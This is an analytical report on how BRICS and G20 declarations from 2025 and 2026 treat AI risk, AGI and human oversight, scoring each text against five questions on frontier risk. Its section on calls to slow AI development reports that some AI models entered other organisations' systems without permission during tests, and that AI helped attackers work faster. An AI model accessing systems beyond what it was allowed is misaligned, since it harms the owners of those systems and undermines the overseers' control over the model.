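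The declaration's 25 paragraphs on peace and security do not mention AI. They cover nuclear danger, weapons in space, cybercrime, and terrorists' use of new technologies such as cryptocurrencies. The AI statement's limit to non-military uses cannot explain the omission, because the declaration has no such limit. The leaders had separated AI from security in the same way in 2022 and 2024.

### What Lula, Modi and outside readers emphasised

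The summit discussed AI in the same session as multilateralism and economic and financial affairs, according to Africanews' *BRICS call for IMF reform, fairer AI governance* (2025). Lula opened the session by warning against AI becoming a privilege of a few countries or "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires". D'Auria quotes this remark in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, an article on Brazil's BRICS website, and presents the leaders' statement mainly as a guide to fair access.

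Modi gave more equal weight to benefits and risks. According to PMIndia, he said that AI raised concerns about "risks, ethics, and bias", and that resolving concerns and encouraging innovation deserved "equal importance". He made one specific proposal, for global standards to verify where digital content comes from, which continued his 2023 warnings about deepfakes. He called the statement "a positive step" and invited the others to an AI summit in India the following year. He did not mention AGI or loss of control.

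Most news coverage also passed over AGI. *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025), written for Brazil's public news agency, began with open-source technology, then covered copyright, the UN, work, bias and disinformation. Digital Watch's *BRICS calls for AI data regulations amid challenges with de-dollarisation* focused on payment for content that companies use to train models. *BRICS leaders issue landmark statement on global AI governance* (Sun), written for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, listed four "pillars" that match the first four parts of the statement and left out the fifth, which contains the AGI paragraph.

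Short news reports are weak evidence of what the leaders intended, since journalists choose what interests their readers. Brazil's own account of its year as chair is better evidence. BRICS Brasil's *Brazil presents results of BRICS presidency* summed up the statement as a proposal for "fairer and more equitable access".

Scholars have mostly agreed with that summary. Belli calls the approach "development-oriented and sovereignty-respecting" and sees it as a challenge to rules dominated by rich countries and multinational companies. Rodrigues and colleagues compared the statement with one from the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 42 countries concerned with rights on the internet. The coalition gave more weight to human rights and civil society, and recommended risk assessments and due diligence. The BRICS statement focused more on sovereignty and economic power, and did not explain how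 a UN-centred system would work.

Agonnoude and colleagues counted how often BRICS summit declarations mention inclusiveness, fairness and sovereignty. Between 2020 and 2025, mentions of inclusiveness rose from 11 to 32, of fairness from 5 to 37, and of sovereignty from 10 to 13. The declarations differ in length, and the researchers did not count words about safety, so the figures cannot show that fairness displaced safety. They do fit the general impression that BRICS increasingly describes the world's problems in terms of unequal access and representation. The researchers also see a persistent gap between what BRICS declares about AI and its mechanisms for acting on it.

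### The two Rio texts against the five questions

The hardest question is again whether the AI statement names a frontier risk. The fairest answer is "partly", because the leaders gave computer attacks as an example of misuse, asked for ultimate human authority and mentioned long-term risks, but did not describe any severe harm. The AGI paragraph does not change the answer to "yes", because the concerns it raises, inequality and dependence, are not frontier risks in the sense used here. It does count towards the third question, where the reason for concern does not matter.

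| Question | BRICS AI statement, July 2025 | BRICS Rio de Janeiro Declaration, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Any AI risk? | Yes: bias, disinformation, job losses and malicious use, among others | Yes: job losses, inequality and the misuse of cultural knowledge |
| 2. A frontier risk? | Partly: computer attacks and "long-term risks", with no severe harm or loss of control | No: only "potential risks" |
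| 3. The most capable models or their developers? | Yes: AGI and the "few actors" who might control it, because of inequality and dependence | No |
| 4. A commitment to act on frontier risk? | No: the leaders promise human supervision of AI in general and "reaffirm the importance" of addressing malicious use | No |
| 5. A body, date or report for follow-up? | Yes: the UN panel and dialogue, though with no date for revisiting the guidelines | Partly: an AI study group, with no deadline |

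## November 2025: South Africa's G20 declaration

G20 leaders met in Johannesburg on 22 and 23 November 2025, four and a half months after BRICS leaders had adopted their statement on AI governance. South Africa belongs to both groups and chaired the G20 that year, so it could have proposed some of the bolder BRICS wording, for example on ultimate human authority or AGI. The G20 declaration includes none of that wording. It has a four-paragraph section on AI, but most of the new material concerns Africa, and the language on risk largely repeats what leaders had agreed in New Delhi and Rio. The United States boycotted the summit and tried to prevent any declaration, and Argentina refused to join it.

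### A task force on AI and data

In Rio, G20 leaders had left open whether South Africa would run an AI "initiative" or a "task force". It chose a task force, one of three that year, and named it the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation for Sustainable Development. According to G20 South Africa's *Concept Note and Calendar* (2025), the Digital Economy Working Group had handled most G20 discussions of AI until then, and the presidency wanted to involve finance officials too. The presidency's four top priorities were disasters, debt, energy finance and critical minerals, and did not include AI.

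The presidency called AI technologies a "wake-up call to the inherent risks" of building them without strict rules. It then listed familiar risks: breaches of privacy, biased algorithms, unsuitable data, harmful content, false information, hate speech, racial and gender violence, and growing inequality. It wanted "rigorous security measures" but named no attack or accident for them to prevent. It mentioned advanced systems, such as generative AI, mainly as proof that the technology could raise productivity.

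The presidency worried more about who would gain from AI, because developing countries might supply data and cheap digital labour while importing the finished products. The task force was therefore to highlight the obstacles these countries faced, including poor infrastructure, a shortage of skilled people, weak regulation and a concentrated AI market.

South Africa planned four results:

- an "AI for Africa" initiative to speed up the African Union's AI strategy
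- a Technology Policy Assistance Facility to help governments write AI strategies and laws
- two workshops, one on data governance and one on ethical uses of AI
- a high-level statement that would "commit the G20" to ethical, accessible and resource-efficient AI

South Africa's deputy communications minister, Mondli Gungubele, said the task force's duty was to "coordinate, track, and advise". He wanted all G20 texts to use uniform language on AI.

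Research ICT Africa, a think tank that advised the presidency, wrote in *RIA responds to G20 issue statements* (2025) that it had helped South Africa extend a "narrow" G20 focus on privacy and security. The new agenda included exploited mine workers, the people who label data and moderate content, and the energy and water that data centres use. It still did not include severe misuse or loss of control.

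### The chair's statement of 30 September

The task force held its last meeting in Cape Town. South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, opened it by warning that AI without strong oversight could "deepen inequality, amplify bias and erode trust", iAfrica reported. The resulting text is the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), a chair's statement dated 30 September.

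The declaration has five main themes: data governance, AI in public services, scientific research, the integrity of information, and the representation of languages and cultures. Its first sentence sets the aim of "optimising the benefits of AI, whilst mitigating risks". The participants reaffirmed the "risk-based", "development-oriented" and "innovation-friendly" policies of the 2024 Maceió declaration and welcomed both UN resolutions from that year.

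They expressed concern about only one danger, the abuse of information. At a workshop on deepfakes, which generative AI can now produce cheaply, some members had discussed how to detect and label them. An annex on data governance mentions "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions. Such systems raise questions about human control, but the annex lists them alongside synthetic data as challenges for data governance, then turns to the role of data protection authorities.

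The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, said that the task force's work had "echoed the BRICS Leaders' Statement". The two texts are close on sovereignty. The Cape Town participants affirmed that jurisdictions "are entitled to develop, adopt and regulate AI", much as BRICS leaders had claimed every country's right to set its own rules. But the main text of the chair's statement does not mention AGI, human authority over AI or the malicious use of AI. South Africa had accepted all three in July's BRICS statement, where they were the parts closest to frontier risk.

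Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital technologies, spoke more directly about very capable systems at a side event for African researchers. Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025) reports that he criticised "a chase for super intelligence" (AI far more capable than people) that might end up "undermining our democracy and our agency". His alternative was shared data and models that many countries develop together, so even he was talking largely about who controls the technology.

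### Why it was not a joint text

The best evidence concerns a related document, the digital ministers' declaration. Research ICT Africa's *Building camels, not horses* (2025) describes how officials negotiated it line by line in Cape Town from 22 to 25 September. The United States did not attend in person. In a video statement, it disagreed with substantial portions of the draft and recommended that South Africa issue a chair's statement instead. The other members went on to agree on a text. At the ministers' meeting on 29 September, the American representative "effectively vetoed" it, and South Africa had to issue it in its own name. The G20's digital ministers had agreed on a joint declaration a year earlier.

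The AI task force issued its text the next day, and the published accounts do not describe a separate veto. In its response to both texts, Research ICT Africa blames "key G20 Member States" without naming them. American opposition is the most likely reason. In November the US embassy told South Africa that it could not support consensus on "any documents negotiated under your Presidency", according to AFP's *South Africa rejects US opposition to G20 summit declaration* (2025).

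Other members may also have objected. Ramburuth, Muthayan and colleagues (2026) list the year's ministerial results in *South Africa's G20 Presidency in a Fragmented World*, written for the Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ), a South African think tank. Nine groups or meetings produced negotiated documents, while twelve ended with chair's statements. In the energy group, Argentina, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United States declined to endorse the text. Nobody has reported a similar split over AI, or any argument about severe risk.

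The AI statement still contains traces of a joint draft. Most sentences begin with "the meeting noted" or similar wording, but a few use "we will promote" or "we encourage". Officials probably converted the text late and missed some verbs.

South Africa had already made concessions to reach agreement on the digital ministers' text. Research ICT Africa says the first draft had stronger language on human rights and marginalised communities, but negotiators preferred "re-using language from previous G20 presidencies". South Africa still did not get consensus. The declaration became a chair's statement, and nobody had a chance to restore the stronger language.

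### The AI section of the Johannesburg declaration

The *G20 South Africa Summit: Leaders' Declaration* (2025) has 122 paragraphs, and paragraphs 44 to 47 are about AI. This section has about 320 words, compared with about 230 in the Rio declaration's AI paragraph. But roughly a third of the section is about Africa, and the one paragraph on AI governance in general has about 130 words.

In that paragraph, the leaders reaffirmed the G20 AI Principles. The task force specified in its statement that these are the principles "adopted in 2019", which confirms that the G20 had not adopted the OECD's 2024 revision, including its provision on overriding AI systems.

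The leaders repeated the Rio declaration's sentence on safety, which lists twelve issues that must be addressed to ensure "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, including safety, transparency and explainability, and "appropriate human oversight". They still did not say who must address them. They did not ask developers to disclose anything for the sake of transparency, and they did not explain when human oversight is appropriate or what might go wrong without it. This was the third G20 declaration in a row to include the phrase on human oversight.

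The leaders promised to promote cooperation and "further discussions" to unlock AI's potential, share its benefits and "mitigate risks". This wording also comes from New Delhi, except that the leaders removed the phrase "on international governance for AI", which had described the discussions in both New Delhi and Rio. The Johannesburg section mentions governance only in connection with data. The leaders also dropped the promise of a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation that would limit risks, which had been the most useful part of the Rio paragraph for frontier risk.

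These cuts must have been deliberate, but nobody has explained them publicly. The drafters may simply have wanted room for the African initiatives.

| Subject | Rio declaration, 2024 | Task force statement, September 2025 | Johannesburg declaration, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | An approach to regulation that limits risks | "Mitigating risks" through "risk-based" policies | "Mitigate risks", with no approach to regulation |
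| Human oversight | "Appropriate", in a list of issues | Not in the main text | Unchanged from Rio |
| Generative AI | An opportunity with unspecified challenges | Deepfakes | Not mentioned |
| Disinformation | A detailed passage | A theme, with ideas for labelling content | Dropped |
| Workers and AI | A separate paragraph | Not a theme | Dropped |
| International governance | Further discussions on it | Wanted, with developing countries taking part | Further discussions, without the word "governance" |
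| United Nations | A role "alongside other existing fora" | Both UN resolutions and the Global Digital Compact | The same role as in Rio |
| Africa | Not a focus | Computing power, skills, data and infrastructure | Mostly the task force's wording |

In the last two paragraphs of the section, the leaders welcomed the AI for Africa Initiative as a "voluntary platform" for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union. They encouraged access to computing power, training and good data in African countries. They also supported "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities", which brought technological sovereignty, a prominent theme of the BRICS statement, into a G20 leaders' text.

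Much of this comes directly from the task force, with softer verbs. In Cape Town the task force wrote "we will promote access to computing power", while the leaders "encourage the promotion of access". The leaders also weakened the language on the Technology Policy Assistance Facility, which UNESCO set up. The task force had welcomed it as a help for AI policies "that respect human rights". The leaders only noted it, and described it as helping countries learn from global experience and research. Such a facility could advise governments on rules for frontier models, but neither text suggests this.

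The leaders were willing to discuss severe harm in other parts of the declaration. In a long section on disasters, they recognised that some risks are "human-made" and called for prevention, "anticipatory action" and early warning. Officials planning for an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would want the same measures, but the section's examples are hazards such as earthquakes, heat, floods and fires. In the chapter on finance, the leaders wanted to reduce the risks of AI and crypto-assets. As in 2023, they cited the Financial Stability Board's work on crypto-assets but no comparable work on AI.

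### The American boycott and Argentina's refusal

AI played little part in the dispute over the summit. In February 2025 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called South Africa's theme of "Solidarity, Equality, Sustainability" anti-American. President Donald Trump later announced that no US official would attend because, he said, South Africa persecutes its white minority. Cyprus Mail's *G20 summit in South Africa adopts declaration despite US boycott, opposition* (2025) describes this allegation as widely discredited.

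A week before the summit, the US embassy told South Africa in a diplomatic note that the United States opposed any outcome document presented as a consensus position "without U.S. agreement". The embassy said Washington would accept only a chair's statement recording the "absence of consensus". A spokesman for South Africa's foreign ministry answered that the country could not allow "coercion by absentia".

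At first the Americans seemed likely to prevent a declaration. In *US makes clear it will oppose a G20 Johannesburg Leaders' Declaration*, Fabricius (2025) reported that several members were wary of defying Washington openly and thought the G20 should never give up consensus. South Africa's sherpa and his colleagues still negotiated for most of the week. A later article by Fabricius (2025) reported that they agreed on a text at 8.30 on the Friday morning, after a night of talks.

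Argentina had taken part in the negotiations but did not appear when the envoys were due to endorse the result. South Africa then had the leaders adopt the declaration at the start of the summit instead of the end. ISS Today's *On paper, it was Africa's G20* explains that this pre-empted Argentina, which rejected the declaration only after it was adopted. Reuters' *G20 summit in South Africa adopts declaration despite US boycott, opposition* (2025) quotes a spokesman for President Cyril Ramaphosa claiming "sufficient consensus". The White House accused South Africa of having "weaponized" its presidency.

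In *The Argentine Republic did not join the final document* (2025), Argentina's Foreign Ministry attributes the refusal to the breach of the consensus rule and the wording on the Middle East. It does not mention AI. ISS Today adds that Argentina had resisted language on gender equality and the UN's development goals, and that Saudi Arabia had resisted language on renewable energy.

### What the dissent means for the wording on AI

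At most 19 of the G20's 21 members supported the Johannesburg declaration. The leaders avoided saying so in their opening words, "We, Leaders of the G20, who gathered in Johannesburg", and in the conclusion they even reaffirmed that the G20 works "on the basis of consensus, with all members participating".

The AI section was probably less controversial than the document as a whole. The United States had accepted most of its general wording in Rio, under President Biden. The members who stayed recorded disagreement on climate-related financial risks, whose importance only "most members" recognise, but the AI paragraphs contain no such qualification.

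For frontier AI, however, US participation matters more than any other member's. American companies build many of the most advanced models, and the US government has more power over those companies than any other government does. Without US support, a promise by the other 19 members to have such models tested would have had limited effect.

The boycott also rules out one explanation for the omission of severe risk. The United States took no part in drafting the leaders' text, so it did not remove a sentence on catastrophic harm. Of the 19 remaining members, 15 had accepted such a sentence at Bletchley in 2023. The exceptions were Mexico, Russia, the African Union and South Africa, which led the drafting. One of those four could have objected, or Argentina could have done so before it left. The members may also have avoided new language that would give Washington another reason to reject the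 text. But they kept language on climate change that the Trump administration was known to dislike, so they will defend a subject against American opposition when they care enough about it. There is no sign that any of them tried to do this for frontier risk.

### How analysts judged the declaration

The IEJ advised South Africa's sherpa team and sat in on negotiations, which gave its researchers an unusually good view of the process but also a stake in the outcome. They call South Africa's presidency a "massive diplomatic success", mainly because it got a declaration adopted at all, but they find the declaration's AI section "institutionally cautious and operationally weak".

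Ramburuth and colleagues regret the loss of two subjects that Rio had covered, the digital divide and the inclusion of workers. They are right about workers. T20 South Africa's *Outcomes Statement* (2025), from a meeting of unions and think tanks that September, had already complained that labour views "remain largely unrepresented" in the G20 process. The loss on digital divides is smaller, because a later paragraph repeats the leaders' promise to bridge them. The researchers also think the phrase "other relevant existing fora" weakens the UN's role, but Rio had almost the same phrase.

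Their wider criticism is that the declaration commits members to very little. The word "voluntary" occurs 27 times, more than the 8 in the Rio declaration but fewer than the 30 in New Delhi's. They quote the law professor Danny Bradlow, who called the text an "extreme example" of general statements for which nobody can hold states accountable, a description that fits the AI section well.

Konstantinos Komaitis reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. He sees the declaration as "a Global South diplomatic triumph" and an important shift towards governing AI as a public good, and warns that the United States could end up following rules written by others. But several of the passages he praises, such as the call for "development-oriented" AI and the support for the UN resolutions, are not in the leaders' AI section.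 They are in the task force's statement, which had only South Africa's name on it. His argument is therefore better evidence of what the South African presidency wanted than of what 19 governments agreed.

Both assessments judge the AI section by what it does for development, equality and the influence of poorer countries, and neither criticises the lack of any reference to catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

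### The two South African texts against the five questions

The answer to the fifth question is "partly". Both texts name bodies that will continue some work on AI by helping countries adopt it and write policies, but these bodies have no deadline and no duty to report on AI's risks.

| Question | Task force chair's statement, September 2025 | G20 Johannesburg declaration, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
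| 1. Any AI risk? | Yes: deepfakes and other abuses of information, among others | Yes: biases, privacy and safety, among others |
| 2. A frontier risk? | No: only "mitigating risks" in general | No: "safety" and "appropriate human oversight", without any severe harm |
| 3. The most capable models or their developers? | No: generative and agentic AI are types of system, whatever their capability | No |
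| 4. A commitment to act on frontier risk? | No: "risk-based" policies for AI in general, in a text that binds only the chair | No: members will promote "further discussions" on AI in general |
| 5. A body, date or report for follow-up? | Partly: the AI for Africa Initiative and the UNESCO facility | Partly: the same two bodies, with no plan for AI under the next presidency |

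## 2026: BRICS under India

India hosted three gatherings in 2026 that produced texts on AI: a global AI summit in February, the BRICS foreign ministers' meeting in May and the BRICS leaders' summit in September. As host, India led the drafting each time, and the three texts share several ideas and phrases. The participants treated AI mainly as a source of growth that poorer countries should share in. They gave much less space to human control, misuse and AGI than BRICS leaders had in their 2025 statement on AI governance. By September this emphasis was harder to defend, because the heads of several leading AI companies were publicly asking for slower development.

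### The AI Impact Summit in February

The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February, was part of the series of summits that began at Bletchley Park. BRICS Business Magazine's *The Indian Initiative* reports that about 600,000 people attended in person. It cites experts at the law firm Crowell & Moring, who saw the summit's new name as a sign of a shift from safety and regulation to deployment and measurable results. It adds that the organisers were responding to people "tired of theoretical discussions about existential risks".

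The summit declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), confirms this shift. It has seven themes: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Under most of them, the governments took note of something optional, such as a charter on access to AI or a collection of successful uses. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times in fewer than 1,000 words and does not use the words "risk", "harm" or "safety".

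The governments came closest to addressing frontier risk when they wrote that it was important to better understand AI's "potential security aspects". In response they favoured "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that leave room for innovation. They also recognised a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. A developer could use such tools to test whether a model helps people build weapons, but the governments did not say what to test for. The declaration barely passes even the first of the five questions, by mentioning AI's growing demand for energy and workers' need for new skills.

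It nonetheless had wider support than the Bletchley Declaration. Ninety countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund endorsed it. Seventeen of the 21 G20 members did so, including the United States, China and Russia. Argentina, South Africa, Türkiye and the African Union are not listed as endorsers. Ten of the eleven BRICS members, all except South Africa, endorsed the text, whereas six had accepted the Bletchley Declaration.

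Fifteen G20 members have therefore accepted both the declaration that warns of catastrophic harm and the one that does not use the word "risk". By February 2026, governments had left severe risk out of the specialised summit's declaration too, which weakens the explanation that they keep it out of G20 and BRICS texts because they leave it to that summit. They may have been relying on the United Nations or on private contacts with AI companies instead, but the declaration does not mention either as a way to deal with severe risk.

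### The foreign ministers' statement of May

BRICS foreign ministers met in New Delhi on 14 and 15 May. They could not agree on a joint text because of the war in the Middle East, so India issued a *Chair's Statement and Outcome Document at BRICS Foreign Ministers' Meeting* (2026). *The Delhi Meeting*, published by India's World, counts 63 paragraphs in the statement, of which two carry reservations and one records differing views on the Middle East. The reservations concern Gaza and the Red Sea, and no member recorded an objection to paragraph 49, on AI.

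The ministers began that paragraph with the "immense opportunity" that AI offers for growth and sustainable development. They then listed areas for international cooperation in one long sentence, which closely follows the themes of India's summit three months earlier:

| Theme of the AI Impact Summit | Wording in the BRICS ministers' sentence |
|---|---|
| "Democratizing AI resources" | "Enhancing accessibility of AI resources" |
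| "Energy efficiency of AI systems" | "Promoting energy efficiency of AI systems" |
| "Use of AI in science" | "Fostering AI Science and Innovation" |
| "Trustworthiness of AI systems" | "Developing trustworthy AI technologies" |
| "Use of AI for economic growth and social good" | "Leveraging AI for economic growth and social good" |
| No equivalent | "Mitigating potential risks" |

The last row is the most interesting because the February declaration did not mention risk. The ministers also wanted to ensure the "safety" of AI resources, another word missing from that declaration. The change was small, since BRICS leaders had already used "potential risks" in their main declaration of 2025, and neither text says what the risks are. The May sentence lists reducing them as one of several steps towards a "just, fair, equitable and prosperous future", especially for the Global South.

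At the end of the paragraph, the ministers "committed to implement" the 2025 statement on AI governance. This commitment is strongly worded for a BRICS text and indirectly covers everything the leaders had agreed in Rio, including ultimate human authority over AI, systems that help detect misuse, and a prudent approach to AGI. The ministers did not say which of these to start with, who would do the work or when. Since the 2025 guidelines leave much to national policy, a government could claim to be implementing them already.

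In two paragraphs about India's own priorities for its year as chair, the ministers mentioned digital public infrastructure, start-ups, skills and "emerging technologies", but not AI safety or any danger from AI.

The ministers attributed only two specific harms to AI, job displacement and inequality, in a paragraph on labour. They covered cybercrime, malicious software and deepfakes separately, as problems of digital technology in general. They were most specific about fraud, expressing "serious concerns" about scam compounds, where organised groups run online fraud. They wanted police, customs, tax and financial authorities to share information, dismantle the networks and recover the money. They did not mention that AI can make such fraud cheaper and more convincing. Elsewhere they supported an early warning system for mass outbreaks of disease, again without mentioning AI. Earlier BRICS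 texts also discussed large-scale dangers and AI in separate paragraphs.

### The science academies' statement of June

In June, the BRICS science academies addressed AI in the *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026), published by the Indian National Science Academy (INSA). Academies from eight member countries and five partner countries support the statement. The other three members, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, are not listed.

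The academies' general worry was that AI capability "remains concentrated in a few countries and firms". BRICS leaders had raised a similar concern about AGI a year earlier. The academies then discussed five fields where AI could help: materials and manufacturing, health, climate, farming, and disaster management.

The academies were more precise than the ministers about how AI can fail. Predictions of new materials still need to be confirmed by experiment. Medical systems can be opaque, biased or "poorly suited to local populations". Tools that forecast disasters depend on reliable historical data, which poorer countries often lack. The academies suggested a BRICS research network that could share standards, write ethical and regulatory guidelines, run joint pilot projects and compare AI tools on common benchmarks.

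All of these are ordinary failures, in which someone relies on a system's poor answer. The academies recommended AI for designing drugs and predicting disease outbreaks, but did not discuss whether similar tools might help someone produce a dangerous pathogen or poison. Their focus on AI for sustainable development may explain the omission. Still, they are among the few BRICS bodies with the expertise to raise the issue, and they did recommend "risk-based governance" for health.

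The academies' proposed network could help with frontier risk if members wanted it to, because the laboratories that compare medical tools could learn to test general-purpose models for dangerous abilities. The academies did not propose this, and they stressed that regulation should respect the "particularity of each country", which would make common tests harder to agree on.

### AI in the New Delhi declaration

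BRICS leaders adopted their declaration on 12 September, by consensus, after negotiators had settled the dispute between Iran and the UAE (Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026)). Xinhua, China's state news agency, issued an abridged Chinese version the same day. It appears in People's Daily Online's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（摘要）* (2026) and has three sentences mainly about AI, in the chapter on economic growth:

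- The leaders recognise that AI offers immense opportunities for growth and sustainable development.
- They call the use of AI for growth and social good essential to a just, fair, equal and prosperous future, particularly for the Global South.
- They praise the World AI Conference in Shanghai and its high-level meeting on AI governance.

All three sentences closely follow the ministers' paragraph from May. In the English report *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhu, 2026), the leaders recognise "immense opportunities to stimulate economic growth and sustainable development for all". The ministers' wording was the same except for the singular "immense opportunity". The sherpas evidently reused a paragraph that nobody had contested.

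News coverage suggests that the full paragraph also kept some of the May language on safety. Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, an opinion piece for The Pioneer, writes that the leaders called for access, safety, security and international cooperation, and that they recognised AI risks but treated safety as "one item in a list of desirable outcomes". This description also fits the ministers' long sentence in May, which supports the idea that the leaders adopted most of it.

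| Subject | BRICS AI statement, July 2025 | Ministers' statement, May 2026 | Leaders' declaration, September 2026, as summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | A separate paragraph | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Long-term risks | Mentioned, without examples | Only "potential risks" | Only AI risks in general |
| Malicious use of AI | Four examples, including computer attacks | Misuse of digital technology in general | Not mentioned |
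| Human control | "Ultimate authority and oversight from humans" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| The 2025 statement itself | | A commitment to implement it | Not mentioned |

The last column needs caution because Xinhua's abridgement is poor evidence of what the leaders left out. It includes praise for the conference in Shanghai but not for India's own AI summit. The ministers had congratulated India on that summit in May, and India is unlikely to have removed the compliment from a declaration it was drafting. Chinese editors more likely cut it. They may also have cut a mention of safety, since they kept only growth and social good from what was probably a longer list.

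The May paragraph is therefore a better guide. It does not mention AGI, long-term risks or malicious use, so the leaders probably dropped the first two from their AI paragraph. They are less certain to have dropped malicious use, because the ministers had covered the misuse of technology in a paragraph on digital security, and the leaders could have mentioned AI there.

Even if all three are missing, BRICS has not necessarily retreated. In July 2025 its leaders left AGI out of their main declaration but gave it a paragraph in the separate AI statement the same day. The 2025 BRICS guidelines remain in place, and just four months before the New Delhi summit, ministers promised to implement them. A summary paragraph in a long declaration has room for only a few priorities, and the leaders evidently chose growth, access and fairness. They put AI in the chapter on economic growth. In the chapter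 on peace and security, they expressed concern about the growing danger of nuclear war.

### Xi's open-source proposal and India's digital plans

At the summit, Xi suggested that BRICS countries work together on large language models and open-source AI, according to MK. Large language models are the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, and the most capable are frontier models. The proposal could therefore cover more capable models than the "resource-efficient, specialized" ones that BRICS leaders had encouraged in 2025. If it does, the conflict between openness and preventing misuse would be more serious.

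The governments at India's February summit had been more careful. They supported only "open-source AI applications", and only "where appropriate". An application is usually much less useful to an attacker than the general-purpose model it is built on. The governments did not explain the qualification, and may have been thinking of commercial interests as much as safety.

The abridged declaration does not mention Xi's proposal. The full declaration may not have welcomed it either, because Chinese editors would presumably have kept a sentence in which all the members did so. They did keep a sentence in which the leaders "noted" another Chinese idea, a BRICS network for cooperation on digital ecosystems. "Noted" is weak support, so China does not seem to have won much backing for its digital plans at this summit.

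On industry, the leaders backed two practical ways of spreading AI. They welcomed the start of operations at a BRICS centre for industrial skills, run with the UN's industrial development agency, where members can exchange experience of using AI in manufacturing. They also encouraged every member to nominate a national branch of the BRICS Institute of Future Networks, to which Xi assigned the AI study group in 2023.

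India was more interested in digital public infrastructure, as it had been during its G20 presidency. IANS's *India shows way forward on multipolar digital economy at BRICS Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders welcomed work on a shared BRICS repository of such systems and on pilot projects. The Indian government says it has signed cooperation agreements on digital public infrastructure with 24 countries.

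An article by Tuhu Nugraha in the magazine Modern Diplomacy, which IANS draws on, calls the idea behind this a "multipolar digital economy". Countries would keep control of their own systems while making them work with those of others. They could then combine foreign suppliers, switch between them and negotiate "from a position of choice". A country that buys AI from abroad would not have to depend entirely on either American or Chinese companies. This would protect it somewhat if a supplier raised prices or cut off access, but very little if an accident or attack started with a model in another country.

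### The calls to slow AI development

That September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower gains in AI capability so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him, according to MK. They are among the people in charge of building the most capable systems, so governments could not easily dismiss the warning as coming from uninformed outsiders.

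Recent incidents made the warning more concrete. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their models entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests. Anthropic had also reported that AI was letting attackers work faster, hit more targets and rely on fewer skilled people. MK does not describe any catastrophic damage, but the incidents involve misuse and loss of control, two of the main kinds of frontier risk.

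MK argues that the BRICS leaders "missed the immediate moment". They discussed how societies could adopt AI, but "offered no restraint on frontier development". MK is sceptical of predictions of human extinction and does not want governments to base policy on one researcher's worst case. MK bases the argument on failures that have already happened, and says governments should not ignore these while they wait for worse ones.

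The criticism is a little harsh about timing. BRICS officials had been preparing the declaration for months, and the last night of talks was about the Middle East. A new proposal to restrain AI companies would have reopened a text that was already difficult to finish. But OpenAI had disclosed its incident in July, two months before the summit, so there was enough time to add a sentence of concern. Leaders could also have made their own statements without anyone's consent. MK notes that India's government, despite its forums and declarations on AI, has not publicly argued that some technical progress may need to slow down.

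MK would like India to open talks with the United States, China and other states that have frontier developers. The aim would be a temporary agreement with three main elements:

- Independent evaluators would work inside frontier companies, with access to training systems, safety practices and reports of incidents.
- Governments would agree on levels of capability that trigger extra testing or a temporary halt.
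- Outside inspectors would check compliance, and the agreement would have a fixed date for review.

MK prefers such thresholds to an argument about "an undefined arrival called artificial general intelligence". That is also a reasonable objection to the 2025 BRICS statement, in which the leaders asked for a prudent approach to AGI without saying how anyone would recognise it or what prudence would require before it arrived. A government can test whether a model can break into a computer network much more easily than it can test whether the model is "general".

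MK also doubts that another paragraph in a summit statement would help. BRICS includes China but not the United States, so it could not conclude a pacing agreement between the two leading AI powers. Its members could still support one or ask for a place in the talks.

### Whether a pause would freeze the hierarchy

A serious reply to this criticism is that most BRICS countries have no frontier laboratory, and their immediate problem is too little AI. On the second day of the summit, China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026) presented closing the development gap and bridging the digital divide as two of the group's main tasks. A health ministry that is short of doctors can gain a good deal from AI now, whereas the danger from future systems is uncertain. A promise by Ethiopia or Egypt to slow frontier development would also have little effect, because the companies building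 these systems are elsewhere.

This is a good reason to want access, but a weaker reason to oppose a pause. The science academies' examples include AI that screens for tuberculosis and AI that examines images of the retina, both already in use in BRICS countries. Those tools would remain available if work on the next generation of frontier models slowed. A slowdown could still hurt poorer countries later, because cheaper models often build on methods that the leading companies developed first. The harm would depend on how long a pause lasted and whether existing models were already good enough for those countries' needs.

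Another worry is that a pause would protect the leading companies. American and Chinese companies have an obvious interest in rules that stop others from catching up, even if their fears about AI are sincere. MK accepts that restraint without wider access "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy", and proposes combining restraint with public computing power and AI systems in local languages.

Whether a pause would have this effect depends on its design. A limit that applied only above a certain capability level would hold back the leaders and let everyone else continue, so the gap should narrow. A general limit on progress would keep everyone in place. Expensive compulsory tests could be even worse for newcomers. Governments could avoid some of this by paying for the tests or exempting small models, but a pause would still let the leading companies keep selling what they had already built.

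The reply also understates what countries without frontier laboratories have to lose. If AI lets attackers hit more targets with less skill, countries with few security specialists may be among the easiest targets. MK argues that such countries deserve a say before they "absorb the disruption". This fits the usual BRICS demand for a fair voice in global rules, so a government could ask for frontier safety and a greater role for the Global South together.

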